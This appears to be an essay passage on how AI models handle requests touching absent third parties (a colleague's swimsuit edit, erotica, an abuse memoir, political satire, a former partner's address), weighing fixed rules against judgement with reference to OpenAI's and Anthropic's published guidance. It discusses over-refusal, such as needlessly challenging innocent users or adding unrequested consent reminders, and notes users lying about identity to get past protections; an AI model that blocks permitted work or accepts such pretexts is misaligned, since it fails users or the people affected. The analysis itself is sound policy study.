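The user who wants the swimsuit edit has uploaded a staff portrait and written that the woman is a colleague, so she is identifiable. The edit would sexualise her, or at least show her less dressed than she chose to be at work. If the user adds that she must not find out, that is good evidence that she would object. The picture could reach the whole office in minutes, and it serves no public interest. The model should decline the swimsuit edit and could offer to improve the portrait's background or lighting.

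The case is harder if the user uploads the portrait and types only "make it a beach photo". The person in it may be the user. A model could put the person on a beach in the clothes they are already wearing, which would satisfy many innocent users without undressing anyone. If the user then asks for a bikini, the model could ask whose picture it is. OpenAI's 2025 rules discourage this, since under them the model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking who is in a photograph is not quite a question about intent, but here the model would use the answer to decide whether to refuse.

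Erotica about invented adults passes the first question because there is nobody to harm. OpenAI's model would still have toned down the story under the 2025 rules, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits explicit content, so a model may have to refuse, but it should not tell the user that the story would hurt someone. The answer could change during the conversation if the user gives the heroine a colleague's first name, job and scar. People in the office would then recognise the colleague, and changing the surname would not help much.

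An absent person's objection cannot always decide whether a model helps. For example, a model should help someone write a memoir about an abusive parent, even though the parent would very likely refuse permission. Readers who know the author can identify the parent even under a false name, and the book may reach many readers and permanently damage the parent's reputation. But the childhood is also part of the author's own life, and requiring the parent's consent would let people who abuse children veto their children's accounts of it.

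The model can still take some care over other people. A brother's psychiatric diagnosis may add little to the book, and the parent's current address adds nothing. The model should not invent a beating to strengthen a chapter that the author will present as true. It could also help the author separate what they saw from what a relative told them, and suggest getting legal advice before publication. OpenAI's 2025 rules leave room for such painful material by permitting non-graphic references to sexual abuse in personal accounts, even when the victim was a child.

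Satire of a minister is an easier case, although the minister would probably object to it too. The minister holds public power, and criticism of how people use that power is valuable whether or not they permit it. A sketch in which the minister opens a food bank and asks for the wine list needs no consent. A realistic recording of the minister admitting to bribery is different, because listeners might believe it. The model could offer narrower help, such as a script for an obvious impersonator or a recording clearly labeled as parody.

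A sexualised picture of the minister is the hardest case. It might make a political point, and a model that offers a cartoon instead is interfering with the user's choice of form. That interference seems acceptable when the image would be realistic and sexual, since a cartoon can usually make the same point, though free-speech advocates could reasonably disagree. The minister's teenage daughter holds no office and should be left out of the joke.

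The final user says they are afraid of a former partner and asks for that person's address. The user may be a victim who wants to know which streets to avoid, or an abuser who could use the address to find and kill someone who escaped. Both would say they are afraid, and the former partner would object in both cases, so neither fact helps tell them apart.

Narrower help preserves most of the benefit here. The model can discuss a safety plan, explain how to seek a protective order, and direct the user to the police or a domestic violence service. Staff there can check the story and may know how to proceed when an applicant doesn't have the address. OpenAI's 2025 rules lead to a similar result. The privacy rule prevents the model from giving the address, and another root-level rule is that it should try to prevent imminent harm. The model can follow both by helping with the danger without locating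 anyone.

The model would be making a mistake here if it treated the user as a suspect, because most people who write such a message may well be telling the truth, and an accusation could discourage a victim from seeking help elsewhere. The model can explain that it does not give out private addresses to anyone, then discuss the user's safety.

### Objections to the procedure

A model cannot verify consent, and a user who understands the procedure can lie to satisfy it. Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how to handle this. When the professor asks the model to make fun of him, the model should take his word that he is the target. But when a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks the model to change his vote, it should offer only general arguments. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Neither man can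 prove who he is, so the model decides whether to accept his claim based on how much damage a lie would do, including whether it would defeat an important protection.

For photographs, this means a model could accept a user's claim that a friend agreed to an edit if it adds a silly hat, but reject that claim if the edit puts the friend in a bikini. Some friends will have agreed to the bikini edit, and they will lose out. They could usually upload the picture themselves, though a determined user could then pretend to be the friend.

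A more practical worry is that a model would challenge many innocent users, since most requests that mention other people are harmless. People ask how to apologise to a sister, complain about a landlord or answer a rude email. Suppose that 10,000 requests mention someone else and 20 would harm that person. A model that catches 18 of those 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the others would challenge about 200 innocent users, or about 11 for every harmful request it caught. The extra specialists in DiscernBench caused a similar problem by escalating many decisions needlessly.

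In ordinary cases, the model therefore needs to finish the procedure quickly and without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, the model sympathises with a user who complains that a co-worker types slowly, but neither insults nor defends the co-worker. Askell and colleagues also insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. A model that added a reminder about consent to every email mentioning a colleague would annoy its users and protect almost nobody.

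Judgement is also less predictable than a rule, as Askell et al. accept. A user may get a different answer by rewording a request, and the colleague cannot know in advance which pictures a model will refuse to make. The documents do not always help the public either. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and put precision before accessibility. Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic considered the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version for the public (extract on the University of Oxford page *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

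Written rules make testing easier. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. A developer could also test judgement by using matched requests, but it would first have to decide which answers were right, which comes close to writing a rule.

Rules are less predictable than they look when their terms need interpreting. OpenAI's privacy rule depends partly on context, and its rule on abuse covers only "gratuitous" abuse. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The memoir and the frightened user would make better examples than a request for someone's credit card number.

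The model may also misjudge what an absent person wants. One colleague would laugh at the swimsuit picture, and another would stop coming to work. A model that relied on American office norms would miss the danger that even a fully clothed picture can create in some communities. The October 2026 Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user.

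That solution isn't available for the colleague, because the model cannot return the decision to her and should not contact her. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows the model to advise a user about a difficult peer but never to message the peer on its own initiative. The model has to guess whether she would object, so it should consider which mistake she could correct. She can still ask for the picture herself if the model wrongly assumes that she objects, but she may never be able to remove a picture it made because it wrongly assumed that she agreed.

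This reasoning favours caution about sexualised pictures and private addresses, but not about every request that involves an absent person. If a model wrongly refuses to help with the memoir, the author bears the whole loss, and the parent, who wants the book stopped, won't ask the model to correct its mistake. A model that always sided with the absent person would therefore protect powerful people as well as vulnerable ones.

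### Fixed rules, judgement and rules with exceptions

The table compares four ways of handling the five cases. The consent rule prohibits any output about an identifiable person who has not agreed. The rule with exceptions prohibits sexualised pictures of identifiable people and help with locating private individuals, and leaves other requests about real people to judgement.

| Case | Ban on explicit content | Strict consent rule | Judgement, using the procedure | Rule with exceptions |
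|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit edit of the colleague | Allows it | Stops it | Probably stops it | Stops it |
| Erotica about invented adults | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Memoir about an abusive parent | Allows most of it | Stops it | Allows it, with care over relatives | Allows it, with care over relatives |
| Satire of a minister | Allows it | Stops it | Allows it unless it is deceptive | Allows it unless it is deceptive or a sexualised picture |
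| Former partner's address | Allows it | Stops it | Probably offers safety help instead | Offers safety help instead |

The strict consent rule protects the colleague but blocks the memoirist and the satirist. The ban on explicit content gets nearly the opposite cases wrong. A model that exercises good judgement handles all five cases well, but a good outcome is only probable in the two cases where a mistake could do the most damage to a private person.

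Askell and colleagues say clear rules work better than judgement in three circumstances: when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Making sexualised pictures of someone and revealing a private address seem to meet all three. The victim often cannot undo the harm, the model usually lacks the decisive facts, and a user with bad intentions has a reason to invent a sympathetic story. Anthropic's reasons for preferring judgement are therefore compatible with firm rules about these two harms.

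Memoir and satire meet the conditions less clearly. The model can read the text it is helping to write, discuss it with the user and correct mistakes before publication. The range of legitimate stories is also too wide for a short rule to cover. For these genres, the loss of predictability seems worth accepting.

Exceptions to the firm rules should depend on evidence that is hard to fake. A service could allow a swimsuit edit when the face matches a fresh selfie of the user, which is stronger evidence than the user's claim to be the person pictured. It could give out an address that an estate agent advertises for business, much as the model in OpenAI's example can list agents' contact details. An exception for users who say they are afraid would be much weaker, because anyone could qualify by saying so.
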